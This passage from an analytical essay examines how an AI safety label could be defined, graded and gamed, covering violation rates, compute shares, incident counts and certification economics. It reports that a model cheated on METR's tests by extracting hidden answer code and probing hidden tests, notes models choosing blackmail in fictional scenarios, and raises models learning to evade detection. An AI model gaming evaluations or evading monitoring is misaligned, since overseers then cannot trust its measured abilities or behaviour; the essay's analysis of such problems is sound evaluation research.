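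Those models are now old. Later work has mostly looked at what models do rather than what they know, and has found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' ratings on a popular chatbot leaderboard and their tendency to avoid unsafe actions. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks among 21 models from 2024 and 2025 (0.08), but a moderate one (0.34) when they expanded the group to 41. In the smaller group, more knowledgeable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety, but this weakened to −0.16 in the larger group. With so few models, adding a handful can change these correlations considerably.

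The scoring rule alone can make a safety score correlate with general knowledge. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test. For the same models and answers, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test.

How much this correlation matters to a label designer depends on the claim. A hospital that wants a chatbot to repeat fewer medical myths need not care whether the improvement came from safety research or from more training. The correlation does matter if the label credits the *developer* for working on safety, because a company could earn that credit by buying more chips. It also matters over time, because nearly every new model will pass a cut-off on a capability-linked benchmark within a few years. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with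 its correlation with capability, and a label could publish the same figure for its own test set. They add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing in particular would also have one.

### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability result shows what a model could do if someone misused it or its developer lost control of it, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to make a pathogen. It measures harm less directly than the violation rate does, because a model may have the skill and still refuse to use it. It also gets worse as models improve, as the −87.5% for biological weapons knowledge illustrates. A label that required low scores would therefore exclude the strongest models regardless of their safeguards. A more workable label would require particular protections for any model above a certain score.

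Low scores are reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get high ones. A developer can lower the result without changing the model by giving it less time, fewer tools or fewer attempts, or by testing the version that refuses dangerous requests. The Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to explain how they drew out the model's abilities. They must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model tested at full capability. SB 53's public summary doesn't have to include the explanation or the comparison.

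Even a careful outside tester may be unable to settle on one number. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others its submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

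| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The model would qualify for a label that required a horizon below 24 hours under METR's standard rule, but not under the other two. None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure ignores the skill it takes to find a hidden answer, which is worrying in its own way. Counting it as success credits the model with programming work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

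METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A label with a fixed numerical cut-off doesn't allow experts to weigh evidence in this way.

### Resources given to safety

Compute, staff and money are inputs, so they are only indirectly related to harm. A company may spend heavily on safety research that produces nothing useful. The case for including them is that safety research partly concerns systems that don't exist yet and so can't be tested. A developer that gives this work too few resources today may have no safeguards ready when it needs them.

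Developers can also change the figures very easily. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research and development in a year, 8 of them for safety research. Its safety share is 8%, below the hypothetical label's 10% minimum. The developer then reconsiders two definitions.

The first decision concerns post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Because this stage teaches the model to refuse some requests, the developer counts 4 units of ordinary post-training as safety research. It also classifies its final training runs, which used 40 units, as production rather than research because they made the models it sells, and leaves them out of the total.

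| What the developer counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, out of all R&D compute | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Safety research plus ordinary post-training | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Safety research, with final training runs left out of the total | 8 / 60 | 13.3% |
| Both changes | 12 / 60 | 20% |

The share has more than doubled, and every chip is doing the same work as before. Either change alone would win the label.

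There are reasonable arguments for both changes, so the label's rules have to settle the matter in advance. The argument for the post-training change is weaker than it sounds, because much of post-training teaches a model to give answers people like, and Ren and colleagues found that benchmarks of how much people like a model's answers largely track capability. They also describe "safety by association", in which people treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. Counting compute by team would build the same assumption into the metric.

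The choice of unit also affects the result. Suppose safety researchers use 12 of every 100 chip-hours, but on older chips that do half as much work per hour. Their share is 12% by chip-hours but only 6.4% (6 out of 94) by work done. Staff shares similarly depend on how part-time work is counted. If a company of 1,000 has 50 full-time safety researchers and 100 engineers who each spend one day a week on safety, its safety staff could be 5% of the total counting only the full-time researchers, 7% counting the engineers by time spent, or 15% counting everyone who works on safety.

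OpenAI's best-known safety pledge had this problem. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

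The sources were anonymous, and no compute records have been published to confirm their account. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

One of the sources also told Kahn that the company never made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. A tiny first-year allocation would have been consistent with that last reading, so even an outsider with full access to the accounts couldn't have said whether OpenAI was on track. The pledge also covered compute secured by July 2023, so if the company's supply later grew fivefold, the promised 20% would come to only 4% of the new supply.

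Neither of the two reporting regimes would have exposed this, since neither asks for safety's share of compute.

### Process

Process metrics record whether a developer took a step that ought to reduce risk, such as letting outsiders test a model before release or installing a filter. They are easy to state and fairly easy to check. But how much a step reduces harm depends on how well the developer carried it out, which a yes-or-no answer leaves out. For example, a filter that stops 20% of dangerous requests counts the same as one that stops 99%.

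METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case for deciding what "outside testing" should mean. METR had generous access by the field's standards, including to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A label that said only "externally tested" would not distinguish this work from a two-day trial of the public chatbot.

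A better metric would state which version the outsiders tested, for how long, and whether they could publish without permission. Some of its wording could come from the EU code. For research on models already on the market, the code provides legal protection for evaluators who follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. For tests before release, signatories must explain why they chose a particular evaluator. SB 53 requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which a developer could provide in one sentence.

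### Incidents

Incident counts are the most direct measure of harm because they record harm that has already happened. But they come too late to help the first victims, and for the worst risks one would expect the count to stay at zero until the disaster happens.

The main difficulty is that a developer can only count the incidents it finds. If it stops monitoring how people use its model, it will report fewer incidents without making its users any safer. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and shared cases of GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving in internal use. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such cases, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A label that rewarded low counts would penalise this openness. It would be better to require developers to look for incidents and report them on time.

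Incident counts also need a common definition and a denominator, such as the number of users. Ten incidents among 100,000 users is a rate 1,000 times higher than ten among 100 million. The EU code and California's law differ even on whether the theft of a model counts. Under the EU code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), within five days. In California, a theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, or leads to a catastrophe on the scale the law describes (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). A developer whose weights were stolen but not yet used could therefore truthfully report one incident under the EU code and none in California.

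Definitions are becoming more uniform within the EU. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template that follows the code's list of required details, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. In California, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. A label based on incident counts would therefore still depend on the developer to supply them.

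### What a definition has to fix

Most of these problems come from a few gaps in the definition, which a designer can fill with eight entries. Some entries are obvious, such as the exact version of the system. Any one of three others can change the invented label's result.

The choice of denominator can decide whether a system earns a label. Suppose the label requires a violation rate below 1%, and a chatbot tested on 1,000 prompts gives 9 forbidden responses and 200 errors or unreadable outputs. Its violation rate is 0.9% if all prompts are counted, which passes, but 1.1% if only the 800 readable responses are counted, which fails. Unusable outputs can be even more common than in this example. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% depending on the model.

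The scoring rule is also a choice. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that testers usually equate safety with refusal, though some now also ask whether the answer is helpful, for instance by explaining why the model can't assist. Testers also use different software to judge the responses. Two judges may rank models almost identically, as Wang and colleagues found when they regraded their jailbreak results (a correlation of 0.98). That agreement is enough to rank models, but not to decide whether a model meets a cut-off. If one judge is slightly stricter and finds 12 violations where the other finds 9, the ranking stays the same, but with a cut-off between those counts the model earns the label only under the more lenient judge.

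Chatbot results also vary from one run to the next, so the definition has to specify which runs count. A system with 8, 11 and 12 violations in three runs passes on its first result but fails on its average of 10.3. If developers can choose the run, they will prefer to report the one with 8 violations.

| Field | (a) Violation rate | (b) Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact model version on sale | The whole company, with its subsidiaries |
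| Configuration | The filters, instructions and tools that customers get | All chips, owned or rented, adjusted for speed |
| Numerator | Prompts that draw a forbidden response | Compute for projects on a published list of safety topics, without ordinary post-training |
| Denominator | All 1,000 prompts; an unreadable response means a retest | All R&D compute, including final training runs |
| Test set | A named edition of the prompts, with its languages and jailbreaks | Usage records from every data centre |
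| Scoring rule | A named judge, with written rules for partial answers | A written rule for projects with more than one purpose |
| Period | The 30 days before the label is issued | The last full financial year |
| Runs counted | The average of three complete runs, with no run left out | Every job, including failed and abandoned ones |

Other choices would be defensible in almost every row. It matters most that the designer makes them before any developer has seen its own results. The rule for projects with more than one purpose is the hardest to write. Research on how to read a model's internal workings, for instance, may help to catch deception and to build stronger models. One solution is to publish two shares, one for work that is only about safety and one that adds the mixed projects. If the developer in the example had 4 units of such research on top of its 8, it would report 8% and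 12%. Readers could then see how much depends on the classification, though the designer would still have to decide which figure must reach 10%.

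## Setting the cut-off and the grades

Suppose three chatbots have violation rates of 0.1%, 0.9% and 1.1%. Under the invented label, the first two get the same mark and the third gets none, even though 0.9% is much closer to 1.1% than to 0.1%. The designer could avoid this by publishing the rates themselves, or reduce the problem by sorting the chatbots into several grades. Any grade or pass mark still needs a cut-off, and a test of 1,000 prompts is often too small to show which side of a 1% cut-off a system's true rate is on.

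### How much of the result to publish

A certifier that has measured a rate of 0.9% could print that figure, but few do. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018, *Coarse Grades*) found grading data for 174 voluntary labels from OECD countries, only five of which gave exact scores or more than a few grades.

One explanation is that vague certificates are profitable for the certifier. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a profit-maximising certifier and found that, without competitors, its best policy can be to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's 2014 draft of *Coarse Grades* explains that the certifier can charge almost every firm, because all but the very worst pass. The fee can be high because a firm without the certificate would look like one of the worst. An AI label run this way would appear on nearly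 every chatbot and give buyers almost no information.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. His model treats quality as fixed, whereas AI developers can choose how much safety work to do. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) found that when producers choose their effort, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to try. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier then raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. A label therefore won't inevitably become nearly meaningless, but it may, and the share of applicants who fail is a good clue to whether it has.

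Harbaugh and Rasmusen offer a more charitable explanation, in which the certifier wants only to inform the public. Applying takes time and effort, and a middling firm won't go to that trouble to have a mediocre score published. It may apply for a plain "pass", because buyers will then assume it is about as good as the average firm that passes.

In their simplest example, firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its own. Buyers value a firm at the average quality of all firms with the same result, and applying costs the equivalent of 40 points of quality. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 80 apply. A firm at exactly 80 would net 40 by applying (80 minus the cost of 40) and be worth 40 without a certificate (the average of all firms below 80), so it gains nothing. The certifier can do better with a pass mark, or with "honours" grading, which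 gives middling firms a plain pass and publishes exact scores for the best.

| Scheme | Firms that apply | Buyers' typical error about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Above 80 | 21 points |
| Pass or fail, with the line at 50 | Above 50 | 14 points |
| Honours: pass from 40, exact scores from 80 | Above 40 | 10 points |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. Honours grading is the best scheme in this example, but the ranking depends on the cost of applying. If applying cost only 20 points, exact scores would beat pass or fail, though honours grading would still be best. With other distributions of quality, pass or fail can beat both exact scores and honours grading.

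The argument depends on participation being voluntary. If a law already forces developers to publish a figure, replacing it with a grade won't bring in more developers. All five mandatory labels in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's data gave exact scores or fine grades, which fits the theory. But five is a small sample, and they concede in their 2014 draft that governments may tend to mandate labels for qualities that are easy to measure.

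The model also makes two assumptions that fit AI safety badly. It assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly, and that overrating a firm does as much damage as underrating it by the same amount. But if a hospital buys a dangerous chatbot, patients may die, which is far worse than the inconvenience of passing over a safe one. A buyer like this would gain more from a strict pass mark than it would in the model.

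### What buyers do with a simple mark

In these models, buyers work out exactly what a certificate implies, but real buyers may not. American refrigerators offer a good test of this because many carry two labels. The mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's yearly electricity use and an estimated running cost. The voluntary Energy Star mark shows only that the appliance meets a standard.

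Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, studied purchases at a large retailer between 2008 and 2011. Some refrigerators lost the Energy Star mark during this period, although the appliances hadn't changed. This should reduce sales to buyers who follow the mark, while buyers who follow running costs should respond to local electricity prices. Houde used these differences to estimate the share of each type of buyer.

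| Household income | Considers running costs | Relies on Energy Star | Ignores both | Value of the mark to those who rely on it, beyond energy savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The last column is surprisingly large. Buyers may enjoy owning something good for the environment, or they may wrongly take the mark as a sign of general quality. Houde's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

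The mark helps people who would otherwise ignore energy use, but it also leads some people who would have worked out the running costs to rely on it instead. Houde simulated a market without Energy Star and found that buyers would be slightly better off, by about $5 to $12 each depending on income. Most of this gain comes from treating the extra value that people put on the mark as a mistake. With that extra value removed from the simulation, the gain was $3 or less. Houde also kept products and prices fixed and counted only benefits to buyers, so the result leaves out reduced pollution and any improvements that manufacturers made to earn the mark. It is therefore weak evidence for abolishing such marks, though there is stronger evidence that they can displace better information.

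Putting a link to the test results beside the badge, as NIST recommends for software, may not solve this. The refrigerators already had their running costs printed on a large yellow label, and some buyers still relied on the star. An AI safety badge may help a small clinic that would never read a test report, but it may also lead a hospital with its own technical staff to stop reading reports that it used to study.

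Houde suggests letter grades as a finer signal. He also cites a study of Swiss cars graded from A to G, in which only the A grade raised prices. Those buyers apparently treated the scale as pass or fail, with only A as a pass.

### Fixed and relative lines

The invented label's 1% limit is fixed, but a limit can also be relative, moving with the performance of other systems. AILuminate, the chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, sets one of its five grades by a fixed limit and the other four by comparing a system's violation rate with that of a "reference" system.

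According to *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, the benchmark's designers take the two "accessible" models with the fewest violations and use the higher of their violation rates as the reference. Accessible models have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights. The last two columns below apply the rules to invented reference rates of 2% and 0.6%.

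| Grade | Rule | If the reference is 2% | If the reference is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1% | Up to 0.3% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% | 0.9% to 1.8% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more | 1.8% or more |

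A chatbot with a violation rate of 1% would be graded Very Good in the first case and only Fair in the second, without any change in its behaviour. This keeps pressure on developers, because the standard rises as the field improves without a committee having to raise it. The standard is also achievable, since at least two small, open models always earn a Good or better. But a buyer can't tell from the grade how often the chatbot gives forbidden responses, and if every available chatbot were dangerous, some would still be graded Good. MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, warns that a good grade means a system compares well with accessible models, "not that it is risk free".

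That page lists 15 older systems: four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. None earned an Excellent, the only grade with a fixed cut-off. Mixing fixed and relative cut-offs could eventually make the Very Good grade redundant. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, half of it would be 0.1%, so every system that qualified as Very Good would also qualify as Excellent.

The multiples have also changed. According to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), the worst rating in the trial version of April 2024 began at four times the reference rate and the second worst at twice. A system at 3.5 times the reference rate would have received the second-worst rating then and would receive the worst now. The version 1.0 definitions have lasted longer, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* repeats them.

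The grades also apply only to misuse by people with at most a basic idea of how to get round a chatbot's refusals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned Very Good or Good in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, which is still in draft.

Energy Star shows a different problem with relative cut-offs. Between 2009 and 2011, a full-size refrigerator could earn the mark only if it used at least 20% less electricity than the legal maximum for its type, and that maximum was higher for larger models. Small refrigerators without the mark often used less electricity than large ones with it, as Houde pointed out in an earlier version of the paper, *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2014). An AI label that compared agents only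 with other agents could similarly certify an agent that does more harm than an uncertified chatbot.

### Totals and minimums

A label that covers several kinds of safety can combine the scores or set a minimum for each. The AI Safety Index averages its domains, so Anthropic got a C+ overall despite scoring no higher than D+ in existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the combined score is more useful for comparing how companies govern themselves than for ranking their products. A reader worried about one risk needs the domain grades.

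An overall violation rate is also an average across hazards. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, from defamation to weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot could give no forbidden responses on 11 hazards and 100 on weapons. Its overall rate would be 100 out of 12,000, or 0.83%, so it would qualify for the invented label despite helping with one weapons request in ten. AILuminate publishes a separate grade for each hazard, which would reveal the weapons failures.

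Minimums prevent the trade-off, but they also make it more likely that a good system will miss the label by chance. Suppose a system is good enough to have an 82% chance of passing each of 12 tests. If the results are independent, it passes all 12 only about 9% of the time. To reduce this risk, the designer can test each hazard with more prompts, or set minimums only where a failure would be grave and average the rest. Weapons and child sexual exploitation seem clear candidates for a minimum, because good behavior elsewhere doesn't make up for failures on them. The 2014 draft of *Coarse Grades* likewise excludes tests for hazardous chemicals from its model, since failing on one chemical can be enough to fail the product.

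The invented label already sets two minimum standards, so a developer can't offset a violation rate of 3% by giving 30% of its research compute to safety.

### How often the wrong system passes

Even with a perfect definition and an honest developer, a test of 1,000 prompts is a sample. A system's true violation rate is the rate it would show over an endless supply of similar prompts. If that rate is 1%, the system will give ten forbidden responses to 1,000 prompts on average, but seven or thirteen would not be unusual.

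If each prompt is independent of the others, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. With *n* prompts and a true rate *p*, the chance of exactly *k* violations is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from *n*. Adding up the chances for 0 to 10 violations gives the chance of passing the invented label's condition (a). A system with a true rate of 1.2% should fail but passes about 35% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.8% should pass but fails about 18% of the time.

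A designer can protect buyers with a guard band, a margin between the cut-off and the result that a product must show in the test. One way to set the margin is to require strong evidence that the true violation rate is below 1%, meaning that the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below 1%. To do this, the designer finds the largest number of violations the test can allow while still passing a system with a true rate of exactly 1% no more than 5% of the time. For 1,000 prompts that number is 4, so a developer has to show a rate of 0.4% or lower to support a claim of 1%.

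| True violation rate | 1,000 prompts, up to 10 allowed | 1,000 prompts, up to 4 allowed | 10,000 prompts, up to 100 allowed | 10,000 prompts, up to 83 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 44% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.8% | 82% | 10% | 99% | 66% |
| 1.0% | 58% | 3% | 53% | 5% |
| 1.2% | 35% | Under 1% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

Each percentage is the chance of passing on one attempt, so a developer that may retake the test has better odds. With 1,000 prompts, the guard band rejects nearly all systems with a true rate of 1.2%, but also nine in ten of those at 0.8% and more than half of those at 0.5%. A system needs a true rate of about 0.2% to pass reliably. The cut-off on the label would still be 1%, but in practice systems would have to meet a much stricter one, and developers whose systems were rejected despite true rates below 1% would have reason to complain.

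Using more prompts reduces the conflict. With 10,000 prompts, the limit is 83 violations, and the system at 0.8% passes about two-thirds of the time. Raising its chance to 90% would take roughly 20,000 prompts, which is plausible, since AILuminate's official test already has 12,000.

Small samples matter even more for strict grades. To earn an Excellent from AILuminate, a system can have at most one violation in the 1,000 prompts for a single hazard, or 0.1%. A system with a true rate of 0.2%, twice that limit, would still have no more than one violation about 41% of the time. Even with zero violations in 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 0.3%, so the test can't establish that the rate is below 0.1%.

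### Errors that the calculation leaves out

Real test prompts are rarely independent. AILuminate's suppliers could write some prompts as variants of a "seed" prompt, as long as the variants weren't essentially the same. A chatbot that fails on one variant is more likely to fail on another.

In an extreme case, the 1,000 prompts might consist of 200 seeds with five variants each, and the chatbot might always treat all five alike. The test would then have only 200 independent observations. A limit of ten violations would allow two failed seeds, and the system at 1.2% would pass about 57% of the time instead of 35%. No guard band would fix this, because a system with a true rate of 1% would get through all 200 seeds without a violation about 13% of the time, so even a perfect score would not meet the 95% standard. Real variants are less alike than this, and a statistician can estimate the effect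 if the developer reports results by seed.

The invented label now requires running the same prompts three times and averaging the results. This reduces the effect of the chatbot's randomness but doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of prompts.

Mistakes in grading can be larger still. *AILuminate* identifies errors by its evaluator, a group of AI models that judges the responses, as the largest source of uncertainty its designers had observed. They built the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it often marks harmless responses as violations. The resulting range of plausible scores can span more than one grade.

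Small grader error rates matter because violations are rare. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 0.8%, and the grader catches 90% of violations but also flags 0.5% of harmless responses. The measured rate will be about 1.22%, with 0.72% from real violations and about 0.50% from false alarms. A grader that missed a third of violations and raised no false alarms would turn a true rate of 1.2% into a measured rate of 0.8%. Adding prompts makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't correct either error. People have to check a sample of the grader's verdicts, including responses it passed as harmless.

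*AILuminate* argues that relative grades are less affected by evaluator error, because the same evaluator judges the reference system. This holds for missed violations: if the evaluator misses a third of them for both systems, the ratio between their rates stays the same. False alarms, to which this evaluator is prone, are harder to cancel because they make a safe system look more like the reference. Suppose a system has a true violation rate of 0.4% and the reference has 1%. The ratio is 0.4, which earns a Very Good. If the evaluator wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses from each, the measured rates become about 0.9% and 1.5%, the ratio rises to 0.6, and the grade drops to Good.

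### Why 1%?

The invented label's limit is a round number that nothing so far justifies, and AILuminate's grades don't justify it either. AILuminate's designers based most of the grades on what current systems achieve, and they call 0.1% the "current ideal". They also state that their list of hazards isn't a tool for assessing the risk of actual harm.

A designer who wants to base the cut-off on harm needs three estimates: how many requests of the tested kind the system will receive, how much harm a forbidden response does, and how much harm is tolerable. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 resemble the test prompts. At a violation rate of 1%, it gives about ten forbidden responses a day, or 3,650 a year. The public may tolerate that many if they are crude jokes. If the designer judges that people should accept at most one a day, the cut-off has to be 0.1%.

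For the most serious hazards, this reasoning leads to limits too low for a prompt test to support. Suppose ten requests a day seek help with a nerve agent, and the designer would tolerate one useful answer in ten years. That is one in 36,500 requests, or less than 0.003%. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit, the developer would need to run about 110,000 independent prompts without a violation. The label would have to rely on other evidence, such as the strength of the safeguards around the model, or make no claim about nerve agents.

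These estimates are rough, and real users' prompts differ from test prompts. The calculation is still worth publishing, because critics can then dispute a particular assumption instead of arguing over whether 1% sounds strict. The 10% minimum for safety research has no equivalent calculation, because nobody knows how much harm another percentage point of compute would prevent. The designer can only cite what other developers allocate or admit that the figure is a judgment.

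Any cut-off needs revision eventually. When the US Environmental Protection Agency reviews an Energy Star standard, it considers how many products on the market already qualify, how well they sell and whether better technology has arrived. It consults manufacturers and environmental groups, among others, and usually gives a year's notice. A revision can affect many products. Houde counted 1,278 refrigerator models that lost the mark in 2008, out of 2,524 on the market. For AI, a year's notice could span several generations of models, so a label may need a shorter notice period and a review date fixed in advance.

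A high pass rate is a good reason to tighten a label meant to pick out the leaders, but not one whose cut-off came from an estimate of tolerable harm, since that label was meant for every system to pass. That kind of cut-off should change when one of the estimates behind it changes. If the service in the example grew to ten million requests a day, a violation rate of 1% would mean 100 forbidden responses a day instead of ten. The developer would still qualify for the label, but the cut-off would have to fall to 0.1% to keep the harm at its old level.

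## How a developer can reach the cut-off without being safer

A developer that cuts its system's violation rate from 5% to 1.1% gets nothing from the invented label, but would get the full reward by cutting the rate another tenth of a percentage point. If real progress stalls just short of the cut-off, the developer may look for an easier way to reach it.

How far it will go depends on a few quantities. The label is worth G to the developer, for example in extra sales. The developer's true figure misses the cut-off by d percentage points, and disguising the gap costs k × d², since a large gap takes much more disguising than a small one. An auditor detects the manipulation with probability p, in which case the developer pays a penalty F. A developer interested only in money will manipulate when

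G > kd² + pF

Suppose G is 10, k is 2.5 and F is 30, with amounts of money in millions of dollars. Nobody has measured these values for an AI label, so only the pattern matters.

| Chance of detection | Largest gap worth faking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points |
| 10% | About 1.7 points |
| 20% | About 1.3 points |
| One third or more | None |

A developer that gives 9% of its research compute to safety is one percentage point short of condition (b). Faking that point costs 2.5, and a 20% chance of detection adds an expected penalty of 6. The total of 8.5 is less than the gain of 10, so the developer fakes it. A developer at 8% would face a total of 16, so it wouldn't fake the two points it lacks.

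Under this formula, a developer keeps the label's full value even if an auditor catches the manipulation. If the certifier instead removes the label immediately, the left side falls to (1 − p)G, and a detection probability of one quarter is enough to stop all manipulation.

Finer grades also reduce the incentive to fake results. If four steps worth 2.5 each replaced the single mark worth 10, developers facing no audits would fake up to 1 point to reach a cut-off, instead of 2. With the same penalty, a one-in-twelve chance of detection would stop the faking. But developers near any of the four cut-offs would then have something to gain from it.

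The same reward can also motivate real safety work. Suppose that closing a gap of d points honestly costs 5d², twice as much as disguising it. Without audits, faking is always cheaper. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty of 3 makes honesty cheaper for gaps below about 1.1 points, but gaps between 1.1 and 1.7 points are still worth faking. Once the chance of detection reaches one sixth, nobody fakes, because every gap worth closing is cheaper to close honestly. Both faking and real improvement can therefore produce bunching, an excess of figures just past a cut-off, so reaching the cut-off is not in itself evidence of gaming.

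In the model, manipulation is a distinct act that an auditor can detect and punish. But some ways of getting a better figure in AI testing take very little effort and break no rule unless the designer has written one against them. Without such a rule, the penalty never applies. Developers clearly care about test results. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as the ARC-AGI puzzles.

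### Reporting the best of several tests

A developer can easily repeat the test until the system passes. A system with a true violation rate of 1.2% passes a single test about 35% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests, each with fresh prompts, the chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%.

| Attempts | True rate 1.2%, up to 10 allowed | True rate 1.2%, up to 4 allowed | True rate 1.0%, up to 4 allowed |
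|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Under 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 57% | 1% | 6% |
| 5 | 88% | Under 4% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 7% | 25% |

The 1.2% system rarely passes under the guard band's limit of four violations. But a system at exactly 1%, which should pass no more than 5% of the time, passes 14% of the time if the developer makes five attempts. Lowering the limit to three violations brings this to just under 5%, but the designer can make that correction only if developers reveal how many attempts they made.

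Repeating a test and reporting only the best result also makes the published rate too low. A developer that did this with ten tests of the 1.2% system, using new prompts each time, would report a rate of about 0.7% on average. Reusing the same prompts would lower the reported rate less, because the results would no longer vary with the choice of prompts.

The invented label requires the average of three complete runs, with none left out. A developer that dislikes its average could still adjust the model slightly, call it a new version and start again. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, allowed something similar. Its users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some companies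 could test many unreleased versions and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

Singh and colleagues tested how much an extra attempt can help by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, so a developer that published only the higher score would gain four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated entering more versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain (about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, about 50 points from twenty in another), so the live experiment is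 better evidence.

Many of the researchers who wrote the paper work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They also couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained from its 27 versions. But whatever their motives, the best of several scores will on average be higher than a typical one whenever chance affects the scores.

Testing many versions can be good practice, since customers benefit when a developer tests ten and sells the safest. The developer misleads them only if it advertises the score it used to choose that version, because picking the best score also favours lucky results. A fresh test of the chosen version removes this bias. For example, if a company tests a model anonymously on Chatbot Arena and then releases it, LMArena, which runs the site, treats the score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. Under the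 invented label, at least one of ten versions with a true rate of 1.2% would almost certainly pass, but a version that passed would have only a 35% chance of passing again.

### Training on the test

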